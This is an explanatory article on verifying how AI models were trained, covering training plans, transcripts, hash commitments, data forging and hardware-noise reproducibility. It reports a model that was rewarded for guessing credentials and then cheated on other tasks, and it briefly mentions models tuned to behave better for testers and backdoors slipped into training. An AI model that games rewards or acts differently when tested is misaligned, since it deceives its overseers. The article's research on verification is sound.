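# Verifying how an AI model was built: training plans, transcripts and reproduction

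## Training as a computation that others may want to check

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers that a computer produced by running a program on data. Verifying how a model was built means checking its developer's account of that computation: which data went in and in what order, what the program did with them, and whether the result is the model that the developer sells, publishes or declares to a government. Research on the problem is recent. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that developers keep a log of training so that they could later show they had done the work, and from 2023 other researchers adapted the idea to regulation and arms control. A survey of hardware-based oversight, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), rates the methods as needing further research and development.

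### From data to weights

The numbers that make up a model are its weights. A language model takes in a text, runs it through a long series of multiplications and additions with the weights, and puts out a prediction of what comes next. At the start of training the weights are random and the predictions worthless. The training program then draws a batch of examples from the dataset, computes how far the model's predictions fall from the right answers (a quantity known as the loss), and works out in which direction each weight would have to move for the loss to shrink. These directions together form the gradient, and one adjustment of all the weights is a gradient step. In slightly simplified form, Jia and colleagues write it as

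Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · gᵢ

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights after step i, gᵢ for the gradient of the average loss on the current batch, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

A training run repeats this many thousands of times. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by current standards. The model had 124 million weights, and they trained it for 18,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 491,520 tokens (words or fragments of words), for a total of about 8.8 billion over the run. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 1,000 steps. Developers of large models routinely save checkpoints so that a crash doesn't lose them the whole run.

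A checkpoint good enough to restart from has to contain more than the weights. The optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into steps, usually has a memory: the common optimiser Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each new step by them. These averages are the optimiser state. Two runs with equal weights but different optimiser states will drift apart at the very next step. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, accordingly describe a step as a function with three inputs,

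(θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁) = f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ)

where θ is the weights, s the optimiser state and d the batch of data. Provided the code keeps no other hidden memory, anyone who has these three inputs and the function f can repeat the step while knowing nothing about the steps before it. Much of the field rests on this fact, because it lets an outsider test one stretch of a run in isolation.

The function f depends on hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose and the model does not learn, such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of layers. It also depends on random choices for the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. A computer makes these choices with a generator that expands a short number, the seed, into a long random-looking sequence. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so a developer who records the seeds also records the random choices. Choi and colleagues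 use M for the choice of model, optimiser and loss function, the other hyperparameters, the seeds, and possibly details of the hardware and software.

A whole run then looks like this:

W = F(W₀, D, M, c)

Training takes the initial weights W₀, the data D and the settings M as inputs and produces the final weights W. D is an ordered list because each gradient depends on the weights produced by earlier batches. W₀ is normally generated from a seed in M. If a developer starts from an existing model instead, W₀ is a separate input, and the older model's history becomes part of the new one's.

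The remaining letter, c, is hardware noise. Chips add up long sums in an order that can vary from run to run, and they round as they go, so the last digits differ. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes weights as the "nearly-deterministic result" of the settings and the data. Because the result is only nearly deterministic, an honest repetition will not match the original exactly. Any comparison must therefore allow some tolerance, and a dishonest developer can try to hide deviations within it.

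### Plans, transcripts and fingerprints

A training plan is the specification that a developer fixes before a run: the data and their order, the code, the hyperparameters and the seeds. A training transcript is the record of the run itself. Shavit defines it as

T = {M, D, W}

with M for the settings, D for the sequence of batches and W, in this formula, for the collection of checkpoints saved along the way and not just the final weights.

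A plan contains no checkpoints, because nobody can know them without doing the computation. Someone who writes a transcript after the run already knows the final weights, and can look for false data and settings that seem to lead to them. Committing to the data and settings beforehand prevents this, because the final weights do not exist yet. Shavit gives this as the reason for asking developers to commit to their hyperparameters and batches at the start. He also notes a gap in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because much of the data is generated only during the run. Real runs also depart from their plans for innocent reasons, such as engineers restarting after a crash with a lower learning rate, so a mismatch between plan and transcript does not prove cheating.

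Outsiders must be able to check that nobody has altered the plan since the developer committed to it, preferably without having seen it beforehand. A hash function makes this possible by turning a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrelated fingerprint, and there is no practical way to find a second file with the same one. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint today and show the file next year. A Merkle tree extends this method to parts of a collection. The developer hashes every document, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains. That fingerprint fixes the entire dataset, but to prove that a particular document belongs to a set of a billion, the developer needs to show only the document and about thirty other fingerprints. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer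 begin with a commitment of this sort, covering the data and the initial state. A hash can show that a file has not changed since a certain date, but not whether anyone trained a model on it.

The terminology is not settled. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for people who pay someone else to train their model, has the owner publish a "fully specified task" made up of the initial model, the dataset, the training policy and the information needed for reruns. This is effectively a training plan. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declaration" for anything a developer reports about its computing, whether it resembles a plan or a transcript. Liu and Sharma call their record a "tape". *AIBoMGen* (2026) generates a "bill of materials", a signed list of hashes of the data, model and other files that lets a recipient detect tampering. In policy writing, "plan"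 often means a proposal for governments rather than a specification of a training run.

### Who is checking whom

In the language of computer security, the Prover trained the model and wants to show how, and the Verifier checks the Prover's account. How good the checks must be depends on what kind of cheater the Verifier expects. Most work on the subject assumes a "covert adversary", who is willing to cheat, but only if nobody will notice. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) placed this adversary between the two kinds of party that cryptographers had mostly studied: those who follow the rules but snoop on what they see, and those who will do anything at all. Aumann and Lindell thought the covert adversary was a fair picture of how parties behave in much of business, politics and diplomacy.

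The assumption makes the Verifier's job much easier. The Verifier only has to make detection likely enough that lying isn't worth the risk, so it can check random samples. Shavit, for example, calculates how many chips inspectors would have to sample for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run. That chance would probably deter a company that faces a heavy fine, but a government that expects a decisive military advantage might take the risk.

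Cheats also differ in how much work they will put in. Jia and colleagues consider a cheat who wants credit for a model without paying to train it, so their scheme succeeds if forging a record costs at least as much as training honestly. Shavit's Prover did train the model, holds the true transcript, and might be willing to spend the same sum again to conceal a violation. This Prover is much harder to defend against, so a defence that works in a dispute over ownership may fail in an inspection.

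Checking how a model was trained matters to regulators and companies, among others. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) recounts that, at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before and during training, as appropriate, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments. Outsiders still have little information. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how METR prepared a report on risks at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had to justify each question in advance and could not make a request as basic as "describe your training process in detail".

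When the Prover and Verifier are rival states, the Prover may have the help of an intelligence service. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping a bilateral agreement. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds its *AI 2040 transparency plan* around such a deal and requires that neither government have to rely on trust. Both sides would also want to protect their weights from theft, so the Verifier has to learn enough to be satisfied without learning enough to copy the model.

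Scientists and customers have more ordinary reasons to check training. Liu and Sharma note that one machine-learning conference, ICLR, received 60,000 submissions this year, and that readers who doubt a result can seldom afford to repeat the training behind it. They propose that the people who did the training should bear the burden of proof. In *OVIG*, a customer writes the training plan and hires a provider, but suspects it of cutting corners. A committee reruns randomly chosen parts of the work, and the provider is paid only if every part passes.

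For all these Verifiers, testing only the finished model would be simpler than checking how it was trained, and for some purposes it is enough. But a dishonest developer may recognise the tester's account or prompts and make the model behave better for them, and Choi and colleagues point out that a model can have capabilities that outside tests do not reveal. An auditor who knows that the training data included, say, code for breaking into computers knows to test for that ability. Some questions are also about the past itself. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that is easy to misuse, either because somebody trained its safeguards away or because they were poor to begin with. The model may behave identically in both cases, but the remedy and the blame are different.

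### What a Verifier needs to establish

Choi and colleagues call a training transcript faithful if the training it records leads to the model's weights. In an unfaithful transcript, the Prover might have made up some checkpoints and attached them to an unrelated dataset. The Verifier could in principle check faithfulness by repeating the run, but Choi and colleagues observe that a government doing this for every developer it audits would spend as much on computing as all those developers combined. Practical schemes such as proof of learning therefore rerun only selected parts of the run.

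A training record that leads to the claimed weights may still be the wrong one, if another record leads to the same weights. This is the problem of uniqueness. In the crudest case, the Prover declares the finished weights to be the random starting point, so that no training needs explaining. A subtler method is forging, in which the Prover keeps the checkpoints but replaces some of the data in the log with other data that would have produced almost the same gradient steps. Someone who trained on private medical records could then present a log without them. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi et al., 2021) describes forging formally. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) notes that such attacks seem to threaten any attempt to determine what a model was trained on.

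*The Measure of Deception* (2025), a mathematical analysis of linear regression and one-layer networks, offers some reassurance. It shows that in these models only a tightly limited set of data points can substitute for a given one, even approximately. But a small set is not necessarily hard to search, and large language models are far more complicated. Proof of training data, the approach of Choi and colleagues, tries to prevent such substitutions by tying the random seed to the dataset before training begins.

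Then there is completeness, the question of what the Prover left out. Extra data may have slipped in between two recorded steps. Choi and colleagues concede that their tests would miss a modest amount of added data in a few places, which could be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off. An entire run may also be missing. A company could publish impeccable transcripts for ten models and keep quiet about an eleventh, and as Shavit says of voluntary disclosure, the transcripts would not show otherwise. Baker and colleagues divide this part of the task into looking for undeclared work on known computers and looking for unknown computers. Both take evidence from outside the transcript, for example snapshots that the chips themselves record. (Cryptographers, and Liu and Sharma with them, use "completeness" for something else: the guarantee that an honest Prover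 always passes.)

Even a faithful, unique and complete history may not be sufficient to tell the Verifier what it wants to know. A copyright holder who asks whether a novel was in the training data can find the answer in the record. A government worried about dangerous abilities can find the amount of computation, the kinds of data and the share of reinforcement learning, but must infer the danger from them. Baker and colleagues treat choosing technical rules that serve a policy's purpose as an unsolved problem, separate from checking that people obey them. Intentions are even harder to establish. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), records might one day show that a developer trained a model in a particular way to follow a written "constitution" of principles, but verifying which goals the training aimed at is more difficult, partly because models may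 not have precisely defined goals.

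## What a complete training plan must specify

A complete training plan would let an outsider with enough chips repeat the run and get the same weights, apart from small differences caused by hardware noise. Ravi, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software*, combined the advice of earlier papers into one checklist: the software environment, the hardware, a random seed, the data processing, the training settings, the code with instructions for running it, the finished weights, and documentation. They then tried to retrain TRUNK, an image-recognition model, using its official code and with its principal author available to answer questions. Even so, the settings for one of the three datasets were missing, and they had to use those for another.

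A substitution like that may not matter to a scientist who only wants similar accuracy, but it would ruin a comparison of weights. A Verifier therefore needs a stricter list, which for a language model has to cover several stages. Developers first pretrain the model on trillions of tokens, mostly text from the web. In post-training they turn it into an assistant, using example conversations, tasks that a program can mark, and judgements about which of two answers is better. Apertus, a family of models from Swiss public institutions, is a good test case because *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes both phases at length, including what went wrong.

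### Pretraining

Most of the plan is the data, given as an exact sequence of tokens. A tokeniser cuts text into pieces and replaces each piece with its number in a fixed vocabulary, so different tokenisers turn the same book into different sequences. The first version of Apertus had 131,072 vocabulary entries. For version 1.5, the developers added codes for fragments of images and sound, which brought the total to 266,440.

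Someone who has the final sequence could repeat the run without the tokeniser or the document filters. The Verifier still needs the tokeniser to turn the numbers back into text, and the filters to check that the sequence comes from the sources the developer names. A summary of a filter is rarely enough for this check. Xu and colleagues wanted to respect website owners who forbid crawling, and their exclusion list removed about 2 per cent of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites that appear in a certain database of crawling permissions would have removed about 96 per cent. Either rule would fit the description "we respect opt-outs". They also apply new opt-outs to old crawls, so the same filter could produce a smaller dataset next year. Another of their filters is a trained model that rates documents for quality and keeps the top tenth in each language. A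 plan has to include that model's weights or list the documents it selected.

The plan must also specify the order of the training documents. In Apertus, a program computes the order from the complete list of datasets. Xu and colleagues froze the list before each stage of pretraining, because adding a dataset partway through would have shifted the order and made the program repeat or skip documents without warning.

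A plan must also specify the model's architecture and the optimiser. The architecture includes the number and width of the layers, as well as minor constants that are easy to forget. When Xu and colleagues converted their checkpoints for testing, the conversion program dropped a setting for how the model represents the positions of words. The converted models ran without crashing but scored worse than the originals. For the optimiser, the plan must give the learning rate throughout training, not just one value. In Apertus 1.5, the rate climbs from zero over 4.2 billion tokens, stays at its peak for two stages, and falls along a specified curve to a tenth of the peak during the third. The plan must also include the batch size, sequence length and exact loss.

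Seeds often have to cover dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, as well as the initial weights and the shuffling of the data. Training Apertus involves another random choice, because its loss ignores a random subset of tokens to keep the model from memorizing texts. A seed determines these choices only in combination with a particular random number generator. Ravi and colleagues point out that software libraries use different generators, and cite researchers who could not reproduce a small network's performance after moving it to another library, even with the same seed and data.

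A plan must name the exact version of every library, because a library's name alone doesn't identify a particular program. For example, *OLMo-core*, the training code for the Olmo family of open models from the non-profit research institute Ai2, has optional add-ons for attention, for 8-bit arithmetic and for models that use only part of their weights on each token. Ai2 describes the code as under rapid development and introduced a redesigned version, Olmo-core 3, in October 2026. A plan must also specify the number format of each operation and the parallel layout, meaning how the run divides the model and the data among the chips, because both affect rounding. *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2022) reports that some software for graphics chips compares several algorithms while it runs and picks one. The developer has to turn this feature off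 or record which algorithm it picked.

Finally, a plan must specify the weights that training starts from and any changes made to them after training ends. Apertus 1.5 starts from the weights of Apertus 1.0, so its plan is incomplete without the older model's. The developers kept the old weights, gave random values to the entries for images and sound, and reset the optimiser state. Before publishing the final weights, they removed the part that would have let the model output images and sound, which it never does. The hash of the published file therefore differs from that of the last training checkpoint, and anyone who compared the two might suspect fraud unless the plan included this last step.

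### Data that do not exist yet

A careful developer can write all of this down before pretraining starts. Reinforcement learning is harder to plan because, as Shavit noted, the model generates much of the data during the run. In Apertus, the model attempts mathematics and programming problems and tries to follow instructions with checkable conditions. A program marks each attempt, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

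A plan can specify the problems, the marking program, the number of attempts per problem and the seeds, but in practice these do not fully determine the training. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random. In theory the weights and seeds determine each draw, but a tiny rounding difference will occasionally change one. The text is different from that token on, and so is all later training that depends on it. Timing can also change the attempts. Xu and colleagues used a "fully asynchronous" trainer, in which the chips that generate attempts do not wait for the chips that update the weights, so the version of the weights that generates a given attempt depends on which machine finishes first.

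A plan can specify the training procedure, but establishing exactly which data was used requires a log. A useful log would contain every attempt the model made, its score, the version of the weights that produced it and the training step that used it. With this log and the checkpoints, an outsider can rerun a single stretch of training.

Chen and colleagues used the same idea for ordinary random choices. They interviewed 20 practitioners at Huawei, who knew that fixed seeds make training repeatable but were reluctant to use them, partly because they feared getting worse models. The researchers therefore left the seeds unfixed, recorded the random numbers during training and reused them in the repeat run. Together with patches for hardware noise, this reproduced six open-source models and one commercial one.

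A log is weaker evidence than a plan because the Prover writes it during or after the run. A Prover who wanted to hide a forbidden text could record it as one of the model's own attempts. To check for this, the Verifier can rerun the marking program and calculate how likely the recorded weights were to produce the text. The Prover could also publish a hash of each batch of attempts before taking the next gradient step. That would stop the Prover from editing the log later, but the Prover could still mislabel a text when first recording it.

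### Data that other models wrote

Much of the remaining post-training data comes from other models. Xu and colleagues used Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and MiniMax-M2.7 to generate worked reasoning for mathematics and instruction following. To decide which problems needed such reasoning, they trained an auxiliary version of Apertus and ran it eight times on each problem. Problems that it solved at least once went into the training set without worked reasoning, and the rest went in with it. The final model inherited none of the auxiliary model's weights, but its training data depend on which problems that model solved.

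Other models judged answers used in training, so changing a judge would change the training data. Xu and colleagues found that a published set of safety examples contained needless refusals and some harmful answers, so they had one model rewrite the answers and another check them. Later in post-training, a judge model scored answers from Apertus, and the scores determined which answers Apertus was trained to prefer.

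A developer can put such material into a plan in two ways. One is to include the finished texts, which makes the run repeatable without the other models but doesn't show how the texts were produced. The other is to specify the procedure. The plan must then name each model's exact version, instructions and sampling settings, and the other party must be able to run the procedure. Models with downloadable weights allow this, but a commercial model that runs only on its owner's servers may become unavailable. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that a US export-control directive in 2026 led Anthropic to shut down both models for every user worldwide.

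Even a complete set of texts reflects how the models that wrote them were trained. Xu and colleagues found that some answers in a multilingual dataset mentioned EuroLLM, the model whose developers had built the dataset. They could spot the name and have those answers rewritten. Biases and habits passed on by an older model are harder to spot. To trace them, a Verifier would need the older model's training record, then the records of the models that supplied its data, and so on.

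### Changes during the run

Engineers also change their minds and have problems with their equipment and files. Xu and colleagues discarded their first attempt at the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, which has 8 billion weights. The learning rate was too high and, worse, the run was missing the best English web text, the mathematics and the code, because the files were scattered across personal directories and nobody had a single list of them. A hash commitment would not have prevented this. Committing to the files that the program actually loaded would have made the mistake part of the committed plan, and committing to the data the team intended to use would have caused an honest run to fail the check.

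The larger model, with 70 billion weights, was trained on only half its intended tokens because the team wanted the computers for its next project. Some datasets ran out near the end of pretraining, which shifted the mixture away from its target. An automatic clean-up deleted parts of the tokenised data midway through the project, and the team had to regenerate them from the original scripts.

Some decisions have to wait for results. Xu and colleagues ran two versions of reinforcement learning side by side and kept the better one. Ai2 decided to continue reinforcement learning after it had already released its model Olmo 3 Think, so a plan for the original release could not have included the extra training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that this training took another 21 days on 224 chips, with extra passes over the same set of problems, and led to Olmo 3.1.

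A developer could handle changes made during training by amending the plan and committing to each amendment before the training it governs. For choices between runs, the plan could state the rule for choosing, such as taking the run with the highest score on a named test. The record should also include the runs that lost. They leave no trace in the final weights, but a regulator would need to count them to know how much computing the developer used.

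### How large a plan would be

The storage needs are easy to estimate. The table does this for a hypothetical model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data, the amount used to pretrain Apertus 1.0. All the table's figures are illustrative.

| Item | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and seeds | Plain text | Kilobytes |
| Pretraining data | 15 trillion tokens at 4 bytes each | 60 TB |
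| One checkpoint | 1 trillion weights at 14 bytes each | 14 TB |
| All checkpoints | One every 20 billion tokens, 750 in total | 10,500 TB |
| A hash of any of these | A common 256-bit hash function | 32 bytes |

A token takes 4 bytes because 2 bytes can distinguish only 65,536 vocabulary entries, and 4 is the next size that computers handle conveniently. Tighter packing would roughly halve the total for a vocabulary like that of Apertus 1.0. The 14 bytes per weight are 2 for the weight as the chips use it, 4 for a more precise copy, and 4 for each of Adam's two running averages. Other optimisers and number formats would change the figure.

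The settings and seeds would fit in an email, and the whole plan, including the data, would fit on a few large hard disks. Logging a trillion tokens of reinforcement learning attempts would add 4 TB, not counting marks and other details. Most of a transcript's bulk comes from checkpoints. The developer can keep fewer of them, but then anyone checking a stretch of training has to rerun a longer one.

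### What developers publish

Size is evidently not the reason developers keep plans private, and some developers of smaller models publish most of the inventory. An early example is the research group EleutherAI, which released the Pythia suite of language models in 2023 with many checkpoints and the exact order of the training data. This let Choi and colleagues match Pythia checkpoints from the middle of training with the data the models had just been trained on.

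*SwaFlow* (2026), which describes a suite of experimental language models, goes further by releasing 386 full training states, the data order with an index of documents, the code, and the configuration of every run. Anyone can resume training from a released state and regenerate the data behind any step, because the underlying text collection's licence permits redistribution. The developers did not release all the states they saved, so an outsider would sometimes have to rerun a longer stretch of training than the developers would.

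The general-purpose assistant Olmo 3 came with its full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to *Olmo 3*, an Interconnects newsletter article by one of the model's developers. Ai2 released another fully open model, Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-weight model trained on AMD chips, and lists checkpoints from every major stage along with training configurations, data mixtures and code. A data mixture specifies the data sources and their proportions. To repeat a run exactly, an outsider also needs the order of the data, or the code and seeds that recreate it.

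Xu and colleagues write that outsiders can retrace every stage of Apertus 1.5 from what the project has released. This is close to true for pretraining, though some images that the team downloaded from their original websites may have since changed or disappeared. The published post-training datasets include the example conversations and the pairs of better and worse answers. The list of releases includes a checkpoint from after reinforcement learning, but no log of the attempts that led to it. An outsider could follow the same recipe and expect a similar model, but could not check whether that recipe produced the released weights.

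All of these are disclosures after the fact. They resemble transcripts more than plans because nobody outside the projects held a commitment to the data and settings when training began. Marin, an open project that started at Stanford, is closer to a plan in the strict sense because its developers announce experiments publicly before running them.

The leading commercial laboratories publish far less about training. They describe new models in "system cards", long documents mainly about tests of abilities and risks. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages, but its section on training data and process fills less than one. The section describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models. It states that Anthropic removed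 duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers, and that the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. It gives no token counts, settings or seeds. Much of its wording matches Anthropic's June card for the preceding models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For those models, DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) lists the number of weights, the architecture, the training data and the methods as undisclosed.

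Other laboratories are similar. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared Anthropic's June card with its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best test results. They credit Anthropic with saying more than its competitors about contamination (test questions ending up in the training data), but add that it has stopped disclosing some details.

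The September card gives more detail about reinforcement learning, in its section on the model's behaviour. Some computer-use training tasks had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing passwords and other credentials, and it then cheated in related ways on tasks it had not trained on. Anthropic checked every computer-use task and removed the faulty ones from future runs. It also screened records of the model's attempts for other cheating. A plan that listed the tasks might well have looked harmless to an inspector, since Anthropic itself had approved them. Finding the fault required looking at what the model did, and readers of the system card do not have Anthropic's records of that.

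## Hardware noise and exact reproduction

Even a complete training plan leaves hardware noise, which comes from the way computers round.

Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after every operation. Take a machine that keeps three. It can store 1000 and 1010 but nothing in between, so 1000 + 4 comes out as 1000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the machine adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010:

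(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010

Floating-point arithmetic, which computers use for fractions and very large numbers, is not associative. Unlike in ordinary arithmetic, the grouping of a sum can change the result, because the computer rounds at each step. BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, holds between two and three decimal digits, although chips usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format that holds about seven.

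### Why the order changes

A graphics processor, or GPU, is fast because it cuts a long sum into pieces and works on them at the same time. The quickest way to combine the results is for each core to add its partial sum to a common total as soon as it finishes. These additions are "atomic": the hardware performs them one at a time so that none gets lost. Their order depends on which core finishes first, which varies from run to run.

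In language models, this noise comes mainly from attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the others, during the backward pass that computes gradients. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the same backward pass ten times on the same inputs. The largest deviation in the gradients averaged between 0.0002 and 0.0005, depending on the type of attention, and fell to zero once they fixed the order of operations.

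The choice of program also affects the order of the sums. Software libraries contain many kernels (small programs for the GPU) that do the same matrix multiplication but divide the sums differently, and the libraries select a kernel based on the size of the matrices. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial language models give varying answers even at the setting where they should always pick the most probable token. The company traced this to batching. A user's request shares a batch with other people's, and the batch size changes the order of the sums. Software that picks a kernel by trying several is even less predictable. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran such a search on three GPU models for nine matrix sizes. The search selected the same configuration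 on all three GPU models for only three of the nine sizes. When they repeated the search on a single GPU, the selected configuration changed for one size.

A large run adds another source of noise, because the chips have to add up their gradients over a network. The communication library picks a method based on the message size, the number of chips and the wiring between them. If a machine fails and the run continues on fewer chips, the order of addition changes. *CERTISUM* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that splitting the same language model across four GPUs instead of two changed some of its predicted tokens before any training had taken place. In a 4-bit number format, which developers use to save time and memory, 18 times as many tokens changed as in BF16.

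Finally, chips differ in how their circuits round. Tensor cores, the parts of an NVIDIA GPU that multiply matrices, round in ways that NVIDIA does not fully document. *HAWKEYE* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true sum of four products is 0.002, but an A100 GPU returns 0.0020 and an L40S returns 0.

Each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the differences accumulate. Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model in the 4-bit format separately on AMD and NVIDIA chips, with the same starting weights and batches. The losses differed from the first step onward. Over 200 steps the median gap was 0.75 per cent on educational web pages and 1.19 per cent on computer code, and the largest single gaps were 13 and 20 per cent. The coarse format and tiny batches (one sequence of 4,096 tokens each) probably made the gaps larger than they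 would be in ordinary training.

Some reproductions do not aim for identical weights. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained Ai2's Olmo 3 7B on Google's own chips with different software and judged their success by results on held-out data. A Verifier looking for tampering needs a closer match.

### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible training

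Training is deterministic if repeating it on the same hardware and software gives identical bits, and bitwise reproducible if it also does so on different hardware. Determinism is much easier to achieve, since the developer only has to remove whatever varies between runs on one system, such as atomic additions.

Layout, meaning how a run divides its work among chips, falls between the two. Rhyner and colleagues treat it as a separate property, and it may be the most important one for a Verifier, who might well own a few GPUs of the Prover's type but is unlikely to own ten thousand.

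Terms such as "reproducible" have no standard meaning. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for users of its training software, calls a run "reproducible" if it has fixed seeds and follows the same trajectory on the same system, and lists bitwise determinism as a separate goal. A developer who promises "reproducible training" may therefore not be promising that a rerun would match the original bit for bit.

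### Fixing the order

The obvious remedy is to make the chips add in a fixed order, which involves some waiting. FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention program, has a deterministic mode that makes the cores take turns. Qiang and colleagues found that this mode can cut backward-pass throughput by up to 37.9 per cent.

They also found that most of the waiting was unnecessary. In the standard schedule, all the cores begin with the same block of the gradient, so each has to queue behind the one before. DASH staggers them: core 0 starts on block 0, core 1 on block 1, and so on, each moving along one block at a time. The order of additions to any block is still fixed, but no two cores need the same block at once. (The usual kind of attention in language models, where a token can only look back at earlier ones, gives the cores unequal amounts of work and needs a more elaborate version.)

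This made the backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast as the old deterministic mode. Applied to the worst case, that speedup would reduce the loss from 37.9 to about 20 per cent, though the two maximum figures may come from different settings. Attention is only part of the work, so a whole layer ran about 5 per cent faster on average. In one test with very long sequences, the staggered schedule was slightly slower than the old one because signals between distant cores took too long.

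Even with a fixed order of operations, results can differ because chips round differently. Cooper and colleagues avoid this by using the GPU's general-purpose circuits instead of its tensor cores. These circuits follow a public standard, IEEE 754, that prescribes the result of each operation to the last bit. Their matrix multiplications gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. They tested this on models answering questions, which takes far less arithmetic than training. Badash and colleagues put the advantage of tensor cores at ten times or more for some calculations, so few developers would train a large model without them.

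Functions such as exponentials need separate treatment, because different mathematical libraries may return results that differ in the last digits. Correct rounding solves this by requiring every library to return the representable number closest to the true value, which is the same number everywhere. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a library named RepDL combines correct rounding with a fixed order of operations to get identical results on different machines.

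The same principle can apply to a whole sum. If the computer keeps every digit until the end and rounds once, the order of the additions makes no difference. But an accumulator that can hold any sum of 64-bit numbers has to be 2,098 bits wide, and Rhyner and colleagues cite a matrix multiplication of this kind that was up to 16 times slower than a normal one.

### Imitating the Prover's chip

Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, which leaves the Prover's training unchanged. The Verifier does the extra work by imitating the Prover's GPU on an ordinary processor. To make this possible, they first had to work out what tensor cores do internally.

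One of their tests places a huge number and its negative among very small ones. If the circuit adds the huge pair first, they cancel and the small numbers remain in the sum. Any small number added to one of the huge ones before they cancel is lost to rounding. By trying every subset of the terms, they worked out which ones the circuit adds together and when. They used other tests to find how many digits it keeps, which way it rounds and how it handles numbers very close to zero. The simulator they built from these results matched three NVIDIA architectures bit for bit, on matrices of up to 4,096 by 4,096.

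The simulator covers what happens inside the tensor cores, but not how a kernel combines their results. NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, is closed source, so Yang and colleagues ran experiments to infer its rules for combining results. They then rebuilt its multiplications in an open programming language and got identical bits on recent NVIDIA GPUs. In the process they found a bug in cuBLAS.

Cooper and colleagues describe imitation with Hawkeye as an order of magnitude slower, so it suits spot checks better than repeating a whole run. It also cannot recover the order of atomic additions, which depended on timing that nobody recorded. The Prover therefore still has to train deterministically or keep a log of how it rounded, which one scheme for checking transcripts requires.

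### Making the order irrelevant

CertiSum, Rhyner and colleagues' method, relies on the fact that some sums never need rounding. On the three-digit machine, positive whole numbers that add up to 999 or less give the same total in any order.

The 4-bit format MXFP4 makes this situation common. Each number is one of a few values between −6 and 6, and blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, which is a power of two. The products in a matrix multiplication are therefore whole multiples of some small unit. The GPU adds them up in a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits of precision. If a and b are the two rows of numbers, written as whole numbers in suitable units, no partial sum can need rounding as long as

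T = Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

Computing T exactly would take as much work as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead uses quick upper limits, for example

T ≤ (Σ |aₖ|) · max |bₖ|

The program can collect the quantities on the right while it converts the numbers to 4 bits. If the limit is below 2²⁴, the fast result is guaranteed to be exact. If not, CertiSum tries tighter limits and, if those also fail, recomputes the sum with a slower exact method. On educational web text, 99.2 per cent of the results needed no more than 24 digits. Attention and most weight-gradient calculations rarely pass the test, so CertiSum uses the slow method for them from the start.

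Rhyner and colleagues repeated their comparison of AMD and NVIDIA chips with CertiSum switched on. The losses at all 200 steps, the final weights and the optimiser states were identical, whether they used one GPU or four. In another experiment, on AMD chips alone, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work four times during a run, and again every bit matched. Together, the two experiments are not quite a full test, because the runs on both brands did not split any sum between GPUs.

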